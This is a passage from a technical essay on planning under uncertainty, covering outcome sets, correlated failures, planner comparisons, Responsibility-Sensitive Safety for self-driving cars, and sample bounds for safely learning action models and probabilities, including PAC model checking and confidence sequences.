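Accurate probabilities therefore can't support an unlimited claim unless the outcome set is right. Even a complete set isn't enough. In the earlier full-disk case, a model that gives "copied" any probability above zero implies that eventual success has probability 1, when the true probability is 0.

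Chatterjee argues that knowing the exact support is often realistic, because designers typically know which variables an action may change and need to estimate only how often it does. This seems right for well-understood software, but much less so for a sonar or a disk that can fail in ways nobody has recorded. Some learning methods assume the support is known. The algorithm in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) takes the true support as an input and learns only the probabilities. It also uses the support, with an assumed minimum probability of 0.00001 for each possible outcome, to compute a lower bound on the learner's chance of reaching any given state and action.

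### Two roads and one blizzard

A model with the right support and accurate probabilities for each event can still be badly wrong about combinations of events. In the simpler version of their planner, Goldman and Boddy calculate a plan's probability of success by multiplying the outcome probabilities along each branch, then adding the products for the branches that reach the goal. The multiplication assumes that the outcomes are independent given the planner's description of the state.

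Their skier faces two roads that the same blizzard can close. Each is closed with probability 0.0909, so a planner that ignores the weather concludes that both are closed with probability 0.0909², or 0.008. But a blizzard has probability 0.1 and closes each road with probability 0.9, against 0.001 in other weather. If the roads are independent once the weather is known, the correct figure is

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.001² = 0.081,

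which is about ten times as high. The error gets worse as the agent adds fallbacks. With five such roads, the planner that ignores the weather puts the chance that all are closed at about six in a million, but it is really about 6 percent. More roads would help very little, because in a blizzard each new one is probably closed too.

Records of how often each road is closed would not reveal the mistake, since 0.0909 is correct for every road. The error appears only when the skier has seen one closed road, which is strong evidence of a blizzard and lowers the probability that the other road is clear from 0.91 to 0.11. The modelled distribution is then wrong by 0.8 in total variation, so the Hη bound gives no protection.

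Goldman and Boddy restore independence by adding the blizzard to the description of the state, with separate versions of the road check for good and bad weather. They warn that this becomes unwieldy with many dependencies and doesn't work if the common cause is unobservable. Their more elaborate planner therefore builds a network of causes and effects alongside the plan. It can use this network to infer, for example, that a skier who hears of a blizzard on the radio should fly to Switzerland instead of trying the roads.

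A strong plan avoids this problem, since the product of the two roads' outcome sets includes "both closed". But the product can also contain combinations that never happen. If a road crew always kept one of the two roads open, a planner using the product would still choose the flight to Switzerland.

### What the probabilities buy

Probabilities are harder to get right than outcome sets, which raises the question of how much a planner gains from them. Hertle, Dornhege and colleagues tested three kinds of model on the same problems in *An Experimental Comparison of Classical, FOND and Probabilistic Planning* (CogRob robotics workshop, 2014). They started with a Markov decision process for each problem and removed information from it. Deleting the probabilities gave a nondeterministic model. To get a deterministic model, they either kept only the most likely outcome of each action or turned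 every outcome into a separate action, as if the agent could choose what happened.

The researchers gave each kind of model to a strong planner of its type. Fast Downward, the deterministic planner, replanned whenever an outcome was unexpected. It also received a little information about probabilities, because an outcome with probability p had a cost of 1/p, the average number of attempts needed to obtain it. MYND, the nondeterministic planner, had 30 minutes to compute a strong-cyclic plan in advance. PROST, the probabilistic planner, had one second to choose each action. The researchers simulated every problem 100 times and counted the runs that ended in a dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal.

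The problems came from three domains. In one, a car has a 20 percent chance of a flat tyre at each step, only some places have a spare, and the only safe route is the longest. In another, a household robot tidies rooms and may knock an object onto the floor, where it can't pick it up. In the third, a satellite photographs regions of the Earth under changing weather, with no dead ends. The dead-end counts for the other two were as follows:

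| Model and planner | Tyres (15 problems) | Household robot (10 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, any outcome (Fast Downward) | 15 to 99 per 100 runs | 0 to 88 |
| Deterministic, likeliest outcome (Fast Downward) | 15 to 99 | 0 |
| Nondeterministic (MYND) | 0 on seven problems, no plan for eight | 0 |
| Probabilistic (PROST) | 0 to 20 | 0 |

The tyre problems show the largest benefit from modelling more than one outcome. The deterministic planner took the short route and usually got stranded. MYND never got stranded, but it found no plan for the eight largest problems. PROST handled all fifteen, with 59 dead ends in 1,500 runs. This isn't good evidence that probabilities were necessary, because every problem had a safe route that the outcome sets were enough to identify, and MYND's failures on the largest problems were computational.

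The probabilities didn't help the household robot. PROST avoided dead ends, but from the fifth problem on it took no meaningful actions, because it searched only a few steps ahead and the reward was further away. The model that used only the most likely outcomes did well partly by luck, because the most likely result of each risky action happened to be a dead end, so the planner ruled those actions out.

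The satellite problems show the benefit of probabilities most clearly, because the planner has to judge whether a picture is worth attempting in the current weather. PROST had a better average score than MYND on 17 of the 20 problems, although scores varied a lot between runs. On the last problem, the average penalty was 814 for PROST, 1,144 for MYND and 2,871 for the most-likely-outcome model. In bad weather, the most likely result of attempting a picture is no picture, so planning with that model produced no sensible plan while any target was under cloud.

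Hertle and colleagues say that an entirely fair comparison is impossible because the formulations offer different guarantees. The planners also used different search methods and time limits, so the scores don't isolate the value of the extra information. PROST had exactly correct probabilities when it gained its advantage on the satellite problems, because it planned with the same ones that the simulator used to generate the outcomes. The experiment included no runs with incorrect probabilities.

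## Where outcome sets come from, and whether they can be learned

A strong plan needs a complete outcome set for every action it uses, and someone has to supply those sets. For a software agent, the obvious source is the documentation of the interface it calls. The manual page for a file operation lists the error codes the operation may return, such as "disk full" or "permission denied". Those codes plus success make an outcome set.

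Such lists aren't always closed. POSIX, the standard behind Unix-like operating systems, lists errors for each operation but lets an implementation return others. A modeller can close the list by adding the outcome "any other error" and treating it like the worst listed error when planning. In the file example, the agent would leave the original where it is and report the file. The list then covers every code the operation can return, but this doesn't help if the operation returns "success" after writing the wrong data.

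### Physical limits and traffic law

For moving objects, a modeller can start from physical limits. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can neither brake nor accelerate by more than 8 metres per second squared. After one second it must be between 16 and 24 metres further on, whatever its driver intends. After two seconds the range is 24 to 56 metres, which is four times as wide. Within a few more seconds the range covers so much of the road that a vehicle trying to keep clear of all of it could hardly move.

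Matthias Althoff and colleagues use traffic law to shrink the set, in a method called set-based prediction. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes a program that first computes all the space another car could occupy, then removes the regions that violate traffic rules. Its example is a road with a no-passing sign, where the car may neither overtake nor leave the road. The car may be able to reach some of the remaining places only by breaking a rule on the way. The paper's method removes those places too and encloses all the car's legal behaviours.

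According to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), Althoff's group leaves out any behaviour that would make the other road user solely responsible for an accident. The method can then guarantee that the automated car won't cause a collision within the next one or two seconds.

A set trimmed in this way is no longer complete. If a driver overtakes despite the sign, the real outcome lies outside the modelled set and the proof doesn't apply. A planner that detects a car breaking a rule can drop the rule for that car and predict its motion from physical limits alone, but by then the agent may have no safe action left.

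### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, explicitly relies on assumptions about other drivers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts with the example of a car on a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars. It cannot stop them from hitting it, and could avoid that risk only by staying parked. RSS therefore aims to guarantee that the car never causes a collision, rather than that it is never in one. The car then has to prepare only for reasonable behaviour by others.

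The simplest case is following another car in a single lane. RSS assumes that the front car brakes at B or less. The rear car needs a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and after that it brakes at b or more. If the rear car's speed is vᵣ and the front car's is v_f, the smallest safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. In words, it is the distance the rear car covers while reacting, plus its braking distance, minus the front car's braking distance. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a, b and B at 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap is about 41 metres.

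Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car has to respond as assumed until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over successive dangerous episodes that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a proof that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel, done in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

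Both proofs hold only if the front car brakes no harder than the limit, B. If it brakes at 10 instead of 8, the safe gap is 49 metres, so a rear car that follows at 41 and responds no better than the rule requires will hit it. A larger B adds outcomes to the set and makes it rarer for the front car to exceed the limit, but it also lengthens the gap. With no limit on braking, the gap in this example is 80 metres, as if the front car were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that extreme because traffic couldn't flow normally, and they want regulators to set a reasonable value.

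The worst-case guarantee in RSS is about responsibility, because a regulator's limit can determine who is to blame for a crash but doesn't change how hard cars can brake. To know the chance of a crash, a passenger would have to find out how often other drivers exceed the limits.

The modeller also has to think of the right kinds of event. The single-lane version of RSS assumes that cars never drive backwards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then consider a car that suddenly reverses into a parking space, and add a separate definition of safe distance for cars moving towards each other. Testing can uncover such gaps. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, monitors derived from the formal model check whether simulated cars behave as the model assumes, and the researchers can use any counterexamples to correct the model.

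### Do people notice what is missing?

Psychologists have studied how well people notice gaps in a list of this kind. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts possible problems into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for the event "a car fails to start". Its branches included the ignition, the fuel system and vandalism, with a last branch for "all other problems". In one test, mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. One group saw the full tree, which had seven main branches, and another saw a version missing three of them.

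Removing a branch from the diagram doesn't make its faults any rarer. For example, if mechanics with the full tree put 40 of 100 cases under three branches, mechanics whose tree lacks those branches should add about 40 cases to "all other problems". People in these experiments add too few. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may fail to think of causes that aren't in front of them, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

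Participants in this design estimate frequencies and don't write their own lists, so the results are only indirect evidence about modellers, but they are better evidence about reviewers. A reviewer looking for omissions in a finished outcome set is in much the same position as the mechanics with the shorter tree, and will probably judge the set more complete than it is. It seems wiser to have the reviewer write a separate list before seeing the modeller's.

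### How many trials reveal every outcome

Data can reveal outcomes that nobody thought of. Suppose an agent tries the same action in the same state n times and the trials are independent. The action has k possible outcomes, each with a probability of at least p_min, the minimum probability. Any one outcome stays unseen with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−n·p_min). The chance that at least one of the k outcomes stays unseen is at most k times as large. To keep that chance at or below δ, the agent needs

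n ≥ ln(k/δ) / p_min.

With five outcomes, a minimum probability of 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this is ln(500)/0.001, or about 6,200 trials.

The number of outcomes, k, has little effect on the number of trials needed. With 5,000 outcomes instead of five, the agent needs about 13,100 trials. It doesn't have to know k, because the probabilities add up to 1, so there can't be more than 1/p_min outcomes. Using that limit of 1,000 in place of k gives about 11,500 trials. The minimum probability matters far more. If it is one in a million, the original 6,200 trials become 6.2 million.

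These figures are for one action in one state. The file plan with three attempts per file depends on five outcome sets. If each set has up to five outcomes, keeping the total risk of missing an outcome at 1 percent takes about 7,800 trials per set. The trials also have to be independent. Copying 7,800 files on one healthy disk is closer to a single trial of disk health, so it gives little evidence about failing disks.

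### The probability of what has not yet appeared

The missing mass is the total probability of the outcomes an agent has not yet observed after n trials. It is also the chance that the next trial produces something new. I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of outcomes seen exactly once, divided by n. If 1,000 attempts to copy a file have produced three different errors once each and every other observed result more than once, the estimate is 0.003.

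To see why this works, pick any trial in the record and imagine that it had come last. Its outcome would have been new at that point only if it appears nowhere else in the record. Independent trials are equally likely to come in any order, so the share of trials with such an outcome estimates the chance that a fresh trial produces a new one. (Strictly, the estimate is unbiased for the missing mass after n − 1 trials.)

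The estimate drops to zero once every recorded outcome has occurred at least twice, although rare outcomes may remain unseen. A more cautious approach puts an upper bound on the probability of an event the agent has not observed. An event with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never occurring in n independent trials. This chance is below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. After n trials without the event, its probability is therefore at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence.

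The event can be "anything that isn't on the list". If a modeller writes an outcome set and 3,000 later trials produce nothing outside it, the unlisted outcomes have a combined probability of at most about 0.001, with 95 percent confidence. The modeller has to write the list first. Trials can't contradict a list that someone compiled from them, so testing such a list takes new trials. (Conformal prediction also uses separate data to measure how often a set misses the outcome.)

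The 3/n rule requires enormous samples for very rare events. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at one per million hours and suggest that society will want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. At 30 miles per hour, that means one fatal accident per 30 billion miles. Driving that far once without a fatal accident isn't enough to show that a car meets this target. They prove that a system whose accident probability is p has at least a 13 percent chance of getting through 1/p trials without an accident, and for small p the chance is about 37 percent. By the 3/n rule, 95 percent confidence takes about 90 billion miles without a fatal accident. They add that any change to the planning software would restart the count.

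Simulated driving doesn't avoid the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts the accident rate of one driving policy to within one in a billion. Engineers then install a new policy that has a one in a hundred million chance of making a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may well not model the drivers' reaction, because the old policy never provoked it. Outcome sets learned while an agent followed one policy can have the same gap, because the agent may have no data on the states another policy would reach or the actions it would take.

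### Why no sample rules out a rare outcome

The agent could stop after 6,200 trials only because it assumed a minimum probability. Without that assumption, no number of trials is enough. Suppose a learner correctly declares an outcome set complete after n trials in a world where copying has only the listed outcomes. In a second world, copying has one more outcome, with probability q. The learner never sees this outcome in n trials with probability at least 1 − nq, and it then has the same kind of data as in the first world and wrongly makes the same declaration. However large n is, this probability is close to 1 if q is small enough. For example, if n is a million and q is one in a trillion, the learner has at most a one in a million chance of seeing the extra outcome.

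Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The chance of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads has any probability above zero, and 0 otherwise. Any finite run of tails is compatible with both cases. By the Hη bound, omitting a very rare outcome only slightly weakens a probabilistic guarantee over a fixed horizon, but it can invalidate a worst-case guarantee.

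Researchers distinguish three settings by what a learner knows in advance. In the white-box setting, it knows all the transition probabilities. In the grey-box setting, it knows the support of every distribution but not the probabilities. In the black-box setting, it doesn't know the support either, although it may assume a p_min. With the coin, a white-box learner knows the bias, a grey-box learner knows only that heads and tails are both possible, and a black-box learner doesn't know how many sides the coin has. A worst-case planner needs only the supports, which a grey-box learner already knows.

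Kueffner and colleagues report that most methods for learning such models with guarantees assume the grey-box setting. In the black-box setting, a learner can use part of its allowed error probability to find the support, then continue as in the grey-box case. With a total allowance of 2 percent, for example, it could use 1 percent for finding the support with the 6,200 trials and the other 1 percent for estimating the probabilities. Some methods skip this stage but need a lot of data. One uses only p_min and limits on the number of states and actions, and it needs an extremely large number of samples even for toy problems.

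The trials don't show whether p_min is right. A corrupt copy that passes verification once in a billion times has about a six in a million chance of appearing in 6,200 trials, so an agent that assumes a minimum of 0.001 will almost certainly miss it and wrongly declare the set complete with 99 percent confidence. The assumption is easiest to believe when someone designed the randomness, as in a program that picks one of 100 servers at random. But anyone who can work out the smallest probability from a program can usually work out the outcome set from it too.

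### Learning actions that have only one outcome

If every action is deterministic, observing an action once in a state gives its complete outcome set for that state, but the learner still has to work out what the action does in other states. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, study this problem for agents whose actions must not fail, such as tiny robots delivering a drug inside a patient's body. Such an agent can't experiment, so it learns from trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in plans that someone has already carried out successfully.

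The method assumes that each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are facts that it makes true. (A fact here can also be negative, such as "the truck is not at A".) Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, express what an observation proves as three rules:

- A fact that didn't hold before the action is not a precondition.
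- A fact that doesn't hold after the action is not an effect.
- A fact that holds after the action but didn't hold before it must be an effect.

The learner begins by assuming that every action requires every possible fact and has no effects, so the agent can do nothing. Each observation then removes preconditions or adds effects.

Suppose that in every recorded copy the new disk had free space and the office printer was on. Both facts remain preconditions, so the agent will rightly refuse to copy to a full disk, but it will also refuse to copy when the printer is off. It can't tell which refusal is unnecessary until someone records a copy made with the printer off. In Stern and Juba's example, a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package there and takes it to C. From this trajectory alone, the learner concludes that the truck can drive from A to B only while the package is at B.

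The learned model is safe in the sense that, whenever it permits an action, the action is possible and has exactly the predicted result. The action is possible because the learned preconditions always include the real ones. The prediction is right even if the learner has missed a fact that the action makes true. That fact must have held before every observed use of the action, since otherwise the learner would have recorded it as an effect under the third rule. It is therefore still among the learned preconditions, so it will be true both before and after the action, as the model predicts.

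This proof holds for any amount of data, so an agent with few trajectories is as safe as one with many, though it can solve fewer problems. Juba and colleagues calculate that in a small delivery domain with actions for moving, loading and unloading, the learner needs 324 trajectories to be 95 percent confident that it can solve at least 95 percent of new problems from the same source.

The calculation has the same form as the one for seeing every outcome. This domain has 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A model counts as inadequate if more than 5 percent of trajectories contain an action it rules out. An inadequate model is therefore consistent with a random trajectory with probability at most 0.95. Substituting the number of models for k, and 0.05 for both p_min and δ, gives ln(531,441/0.05)/0.05, or 324 trajectories after rounding up.

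The number stays this low because the 2021 method learns one rule for "move the truck from x to y", however many places there are, whereas the 2017 method learns a separate model for every pair of places. For Stern and Juba's version of the delivery problem, with three places and twelve separate actions, their formula gives about 7,300 trajectories at the same confidence.

Generalising in this way is harder when one object fills two roles. If the only recorded copy action used the same folder as its source and destination, the learner can't tell which role a change belongs to. Juba and colleagues' extended method permits the action only where the result is certain whichever role is responsible. Encoding these cases for a standard planner can take exponential time.

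In experiments by Juba and colleagues, the safe method needed far less data than the bound suggests. They tested it on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. It learned the exact model from one trajectory in eleven domains and from two in the other, a car-parking domain. An earlier learner, FAMA, also found the right models but often needed more data. In the largest version of a floor-painting problem, it needed 52 observed actions, against 16 for the safe method. FAMA also has no safety guarantee, because it accepts any model consistent with the records, which can include a model in which no action has preconditions. The experimental conditions were favourable, with no noise and every fact visible. The researchers also knew the true models and could stop as soon as the learner matched them, which an ordinary user could not do.

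*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) describes a program that can detect when it has finished learning. It tracks every model consistent with the observations, including failed attempts. If only one model remains, it must be the true one. If none remains, either the records contain errors or the domain doesn't fit the assumptions. An action that had two different results in the same state would rule out every model, so the program can sometimes discover that an action assumed to be deterministic isn't.

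Aineto and Scala use the remaining models to build two models for a planner. The "sound" model permits only transitions on which all the remaining models agree, and it is safe in Stern and Juba's sense. The "complete" model permits every transition that at least one of them allows, and it represents uncertainty about an action's effects as a set of possible outcomes. This set is close to a complete outcome set, but it omits the possibility that the agent can't carry out the action at all, so even a strong plan found in this model can fail. The complete model is useful for showing that a goal can't be reached, since if it contains no plan for the goal, no plan exists.

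Aineto and Scala tested how well both models classified transitions as possible or impossible in four domains. They used the F1 score, which penalises both accepting impossible transitions and rejecting possible ones. The complete model generally did better early in learning, and the sound model overtook it as the number of observations grew. For a safety guarantee, the sound model is the one to use even when its F1 score is lower, because it never accepts an impossible transition.

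The safety proof doesn't carry over to domains with noisy records or chance outcomes. Juba and colleagues expect that their method could handle random errors in the records if the error rates are known, but the model would be safe only with high probability. If the domain also involves chance and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, they think learning a safe model is impossible, because the learner can't separate errors in the records from real variation.

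Chance causes a further problem because the method learns from plans that worked. This is harmless in a deterministic domain, where an action that works once in a given state always works there. But a direct file move that loses one file in 10,000 also leaves plenty of successful records, and from these the three rules imply that the move always succeeds. The learned outcome set would omit "lost", however many such records the learner had.

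## What it costs to learn the probabilities

If an agent has tried an action n times and seen an outcome m times, it can estimate the outcome's probability as m/n. The estimate is rarely exact, so the agent puts an interval around it and states a confidence level, which is how often the procedure yields an interval that contains the true probability. A narrower interval or a higher confidence level takes more trials.

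Suppose that moving a file directly loses one file in 1,000, and that the agent wants to know this rate to within 0.0001 with 99 percent confidence. The frequency m/n has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For large n it roughly follows a normal distribution, so it falls within 2.576 standard deviations of p 99 percent of the time. Setting that distance equal to the required precision, ε, gives

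n = 2.576² · p(1 − p)/ε²,

or about 660,000 trials. That is more than 100 times the 6,200 trials that reveal every outcome of a five-outcome action when no outcome is rarer than 0.001.

The formula uses p, which the agent doesn't know yet. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem because it holds for every p. It requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²),

where δ is the allowed error probability, here 0.01. The result is about 265 million trials. Most of the 400-fold difference arises because Hoeffding's bound has to cover p = 0.5, where frequencies vary most. Intervals that adapt to the data, such as the Clopper-Pearson interval for yes-or-no outcomes, avoid much of this waste when the event is rare.

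In both formulas, making ε ten times smaller takes 100 times as many trials. A better statistical method can't change this scaling. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no interval from n trials can be narrower than a constant times √(ln(1/δ)/n).

For a rare event, a relative precision r is more natural. The formula then becomes roughly n = 6.6/(r²p), which is 660/p for a precision of 10 percent. Seeing all five outcomes takes 6.2/p_min trials. Both numbers grow in inverse proportion to the outcome's probability, but estimating the rate to within 10 percent takes about 100 times as many trials.

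### A whole distribution

A planner usually needs the probabilities of all k outcomes, with a total variation distance of at most ε from the true distribution. This distance is the largest error on any set of outcomes, and there are 2ᵏ such sets. By Hoeffding's inequality, the frequency of any one set exceeds its probability by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). Adding this up over all the sets shows that

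n ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²)

trials are enough.

A similar argument gives the cost of an outcome set that misses at most ε of the probability. If the learner misses more than that, then some set of outcomes with a total probability above ε never occurred in n trials. For any one set the chance of this is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−nε), so it is enough to have

n ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

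The two formulas differ only in the denominator. With five outcomes, ε = 0.001 and 99 percent confidence, learning the outcome set takes about 8,100 trials, and learning the distribution takes about 4 million. To limit failures to one in 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, the Hη bound requires an error of at most one in a million per step. At that precision, the set takes about 8 million trials and the distribution about 4 trillion.

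These are upper limits, and easy cases take fewer trials. In the worst case, however, the number of trials needed is of order k/ε for the set and k/ε² for the distribution. If many rare outcomes have a total probability slightly above ε, the learner has to see a sizable fraction of them to get the missing probability below ε. An action with 1,024 outcomes, the number Nau gets from ten independent effects, takes about 710,000 trials for the set and 360 million for the distribution.

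A set that misses 0.001 of the probability is still incomplete, so it can't support a worst-case guarantee. The 6,200-trial figure is for a complete set, and it depends on the assumed p_min.

### Sample, infer, solve

Statistical model checking is a family of methods for testing claims about a system by observing or simulating it. If the policy is fixed, the tester can run it many times and count the failures, without learning a model. By the formula for unseen events, 4,600 runs without a failure give 99 percent confidence that the policy fails at most once in 1,000 runs on average. But every new policy needs its own 4,600 runs, and outside a simulator each failure does real damage.

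A planner that has to choose among many policies needs a model, and most methods get one in three steps:

1. Sample: run the system and count how often each outcome follows each action.
2. Infer: turn the counts into an interval for each probability.
3. Solve: compute the lowest and highest probability of reaching the goal that the intervals allow.

If the final range is too wide, the learner collects more data and repeats the steps.

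Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, presented what they call the first practical algorithm of this kind for decision processes without a fixed horizon. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which means the answer is within a stated error with a stated confidence. An algorithm from 2014 offered a similar guarantee, but on many small problems it would have needed to run simulations for longer than the age of the universe before changing a single estimate.

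In one of the paper's examples, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability. With an allowed error of 10 percent, the 2014 algorithm needs more than a billion steps before its first update. Suppose the new algorithm sees one success and four dead ends in its first five trials. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.48, so the probability of a dead end is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the upper bound on the probability of success falls from 1 to 0.68. After 500 trials, the range for the probability of success is roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

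Ashok and colleagues tested two versions of the algorithm on 16 benchmark problems, with 30 minutes for each. The first was given only a p_min. The second, a form of the grey-box setting, was also given the number of outcomes for each action, but not which outcomes they were. The second version narrowed the range for the probability of success to less than 0.01 on 15 problems. The first narrowed it to less than 0.1 on only six, and didn't narrow it at all on five. On a model of a wireless network, both versions explored every state, but the second found the exact answer while the first still had a range 0.87 wide.

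The difference comes from what the learner must assume about the probability that its lower bounds don't account for. If an action might have an unseen outcome, the learner must allow that this outcome leads to certain success or certain failure. Once it knows it has seen every outcome, it can use the best and worst of the outcomes it has seen instead. On eight of the problems, the learner that knew the number of outcomes for each action found the exact value. Intervals estimated from 30 minutes of data always have some width, so the structure of the outcomes must have determined those values without accurate probabilities.

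The experiments also show why a learner shouldn't estimate every probability equally well. Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, study long-run average reward. Their algorithm computes the range of that reward from the actual intervals for the probabilities, and collects more data where it would help most. They reject the simplest approach, which is to fix a precision for all the probabilities in advance and bound the resulting error with a general theorem. The theorem ignores which transitions matter, so this approach requires an astronomical number of samples even for systems with a handful of states.

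Some states also take many runs to sample because the agent rarely reaches them. Both Ashok's and Kueffner's groups assume that the learner can restart the system only from its initial state. In the file plan, the agent is down to one copying attempt only after two failures. If 1 percent of copies fail independently, this happens for one file in 10,000, so collecting 6,200 trials from that state would take about 62 million files. The learner could pool data from all attempts by assuming that the chance of failure is the same on each, but a failing disk would make that assumption false.

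### Looking at the data more than once

Stopping the loop as soon as the results are favourable can make a confidence bound unreliable. Suppose a tester wants to show that a direct move loses fewer than one file in 1,000. After each batch of moves, she computes a 99 percent upper bound on the loss rate, and she stops as soon as the bound is below 0.001. Each bound is valid for a sample size chosen in advance, but her sample size depends on the data, so the chance that her final bound is wrong can exceed 1 percent.

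If she checked fresh data 100 times, at least one of the 99 percent bounds would be wrong with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Repeated checks of a growing sample share data, so the chance of an error rises more slowly. Kueffner and colleagues use the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far averages stray over time, to show that if the checks never end, standard intervals will exclude the true value at some point with probability 1. A tester who kept checking would therefore eventually conclude, wrongly, that a loss rate of exactly 0.001 is below 0.001.

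Kueffner and colleagues find this mistake in the correctness proofs of most published methods, including Agarwal and colleagues' method. The published answers may still be correct. Kueffner and colleagues looked for a case in which existing tools based on Hoeffding's inequality reliably fail, but found none because the inequality gives such wide intervals. Ashok and colleagues avoid the mistake in their paper, although Kueffner and colleagues report that the accompanying code didn't divide the allowed error properly.

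The simplest correction is to divide the allowed error among the looks. If the total is 1 percent, the learner can allow 0.5 percent at the first look, 0.25 percent at the second, and so on, without ever exceeding the total. Ashok and colleagues halve the allowance in this way. But if each look adds the same amount of data, the intervals never shrink to zero, because the stricter confidence requirement offsets the added data. Collecting larger and larger batches solves this problem, as does reducing the allowance more slowly.

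Instalments still treat each look as if it were a separate experiment. A confidence sequence makes use of the overlap. It is a series of intervals Cₜ, one after each trial, for which

Pr(p ∈ Cₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary confidence interval contains p with probability at least 1 − δ, but this guarantee holds only for each t separately. With a confidence sequence, the guarantee holds even if the learner checks the interval after every trial and uses the results to decide when to stop.

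The learner can build a confidence sequence by imagining a gambler for each candidate value q of the loss rate. The gambler starts with one euro and bets on the result of each move, at odds that are fair if q is the true rate. If q is true, the gambler has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100 euros, whatever the betting strategy. The learner therefore rejects q if the gambler reaches 100 euros, and the interval contains all the values the learner hasn't yet rejected.

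Being able to stop at any time widens the confidence interval only modestly. The best confidence sequences have a width of order √((ln ln t + ln(1/δ))/t). The added term, ln ln t, is only 2.6 after a million trials, compared with 4.6 for ln(1/δ) at 99 percent confidence.

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on benchmark problems in which the learner knew the outcome sets. Each method's score is the average ratio of the samples it needed to the samples the best method needed on the same problem. The 2019 algorithm, with its code corrected, scored 50, which is where their claim of a 50-fold saving comes from. Their best new method, which tests the value of an action directly instead of estimating each probability, scored 1.3. But the best version of the older sample-infer-solve loop, with tighter intervals and a better schedule for the allowed error, scored about 6, so a large part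 of the saving doesn't depend on confidence sequences.

Even with a 50-fold reduction in the number of samples needed, that number still grows with the inverse square of the interval's width. For the same number of samples, the improvement narrows the interval by a factor of about seven.

### Planning models with chance effects

The safe learner for deterministic actions fails when actions have chance effects. *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) adapts it to handle these effects in an algorithm called SAM+.

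SAM+ learns preconditions as before. It drops the rule that a fact which doesn't hold after an action can't be one of its effects, since an effect may occur only some of the time. Instead, it gives an interval for the probability that the action makes each fact true. Let n be the number of recorded uses of the action in which the fact was false beforehand, and let m be the number in which it became true. For an error allowance δ′, the intervals are:

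- from 0 to ln(1/δ′)/n, if the fact never became true;
- from 1 − ln(1/δ′)/n to 1, if it always did;
- m/n ± √(ln(2/δ′)/(2n)), if it sometimes did.

To be 99 percent confident in a model with ten facts and three actions, the learner uses δ′ = 0.01/60. After 10,000 recorded moves in which the file always arrived, the model's upper bound on the probability that a move fails to deliver the file is 0.00087. The deterministic learner would have set this probability to zero. After the same number of records, the interval for the probability of a fact that sometimes became true is ±0.022, about 50 times as wide. SAM+ therefore learns that an effect is rare or nearly certain much faster than it learns the probability of an effect that varies.

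These intervals are valid only if nobody has removed failed plans from the records.

Juba and Stern prove two guarantees. The first is safety: with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true probabilities, and every action the model permits is possible. The second is approximate completeness. Suppose the recorded policies succeed with probability p and take L steps on average. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, a planner using the learned model can find policies that succeed with probability at least p − ε, given

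m ≥ 4096 · |A|² |F|³ L² / ((1 − ε)⁴ ε⁴) · ln(4|F||A|/δ)

recorded runs, where |A| is the number of actions and |F| the number of facts.

This bound is polynomial, but it is too large to help in deciding how much data to collect. In a delivery problem with seven facts, twelve actions and plans of ten steps, it would take nearly 4 × 10¹⁶ runs to be 95 percent confident of losing at most 5 percentage points in the success rate. For deterministic actions, the number of runs in Juba and colleagues' bound grows only linearly with the size of the model, and it was about 7,300 for the delivery problem. The proof behind the larger number is loose, so the gap overstates the real difference in the number of runs needed.

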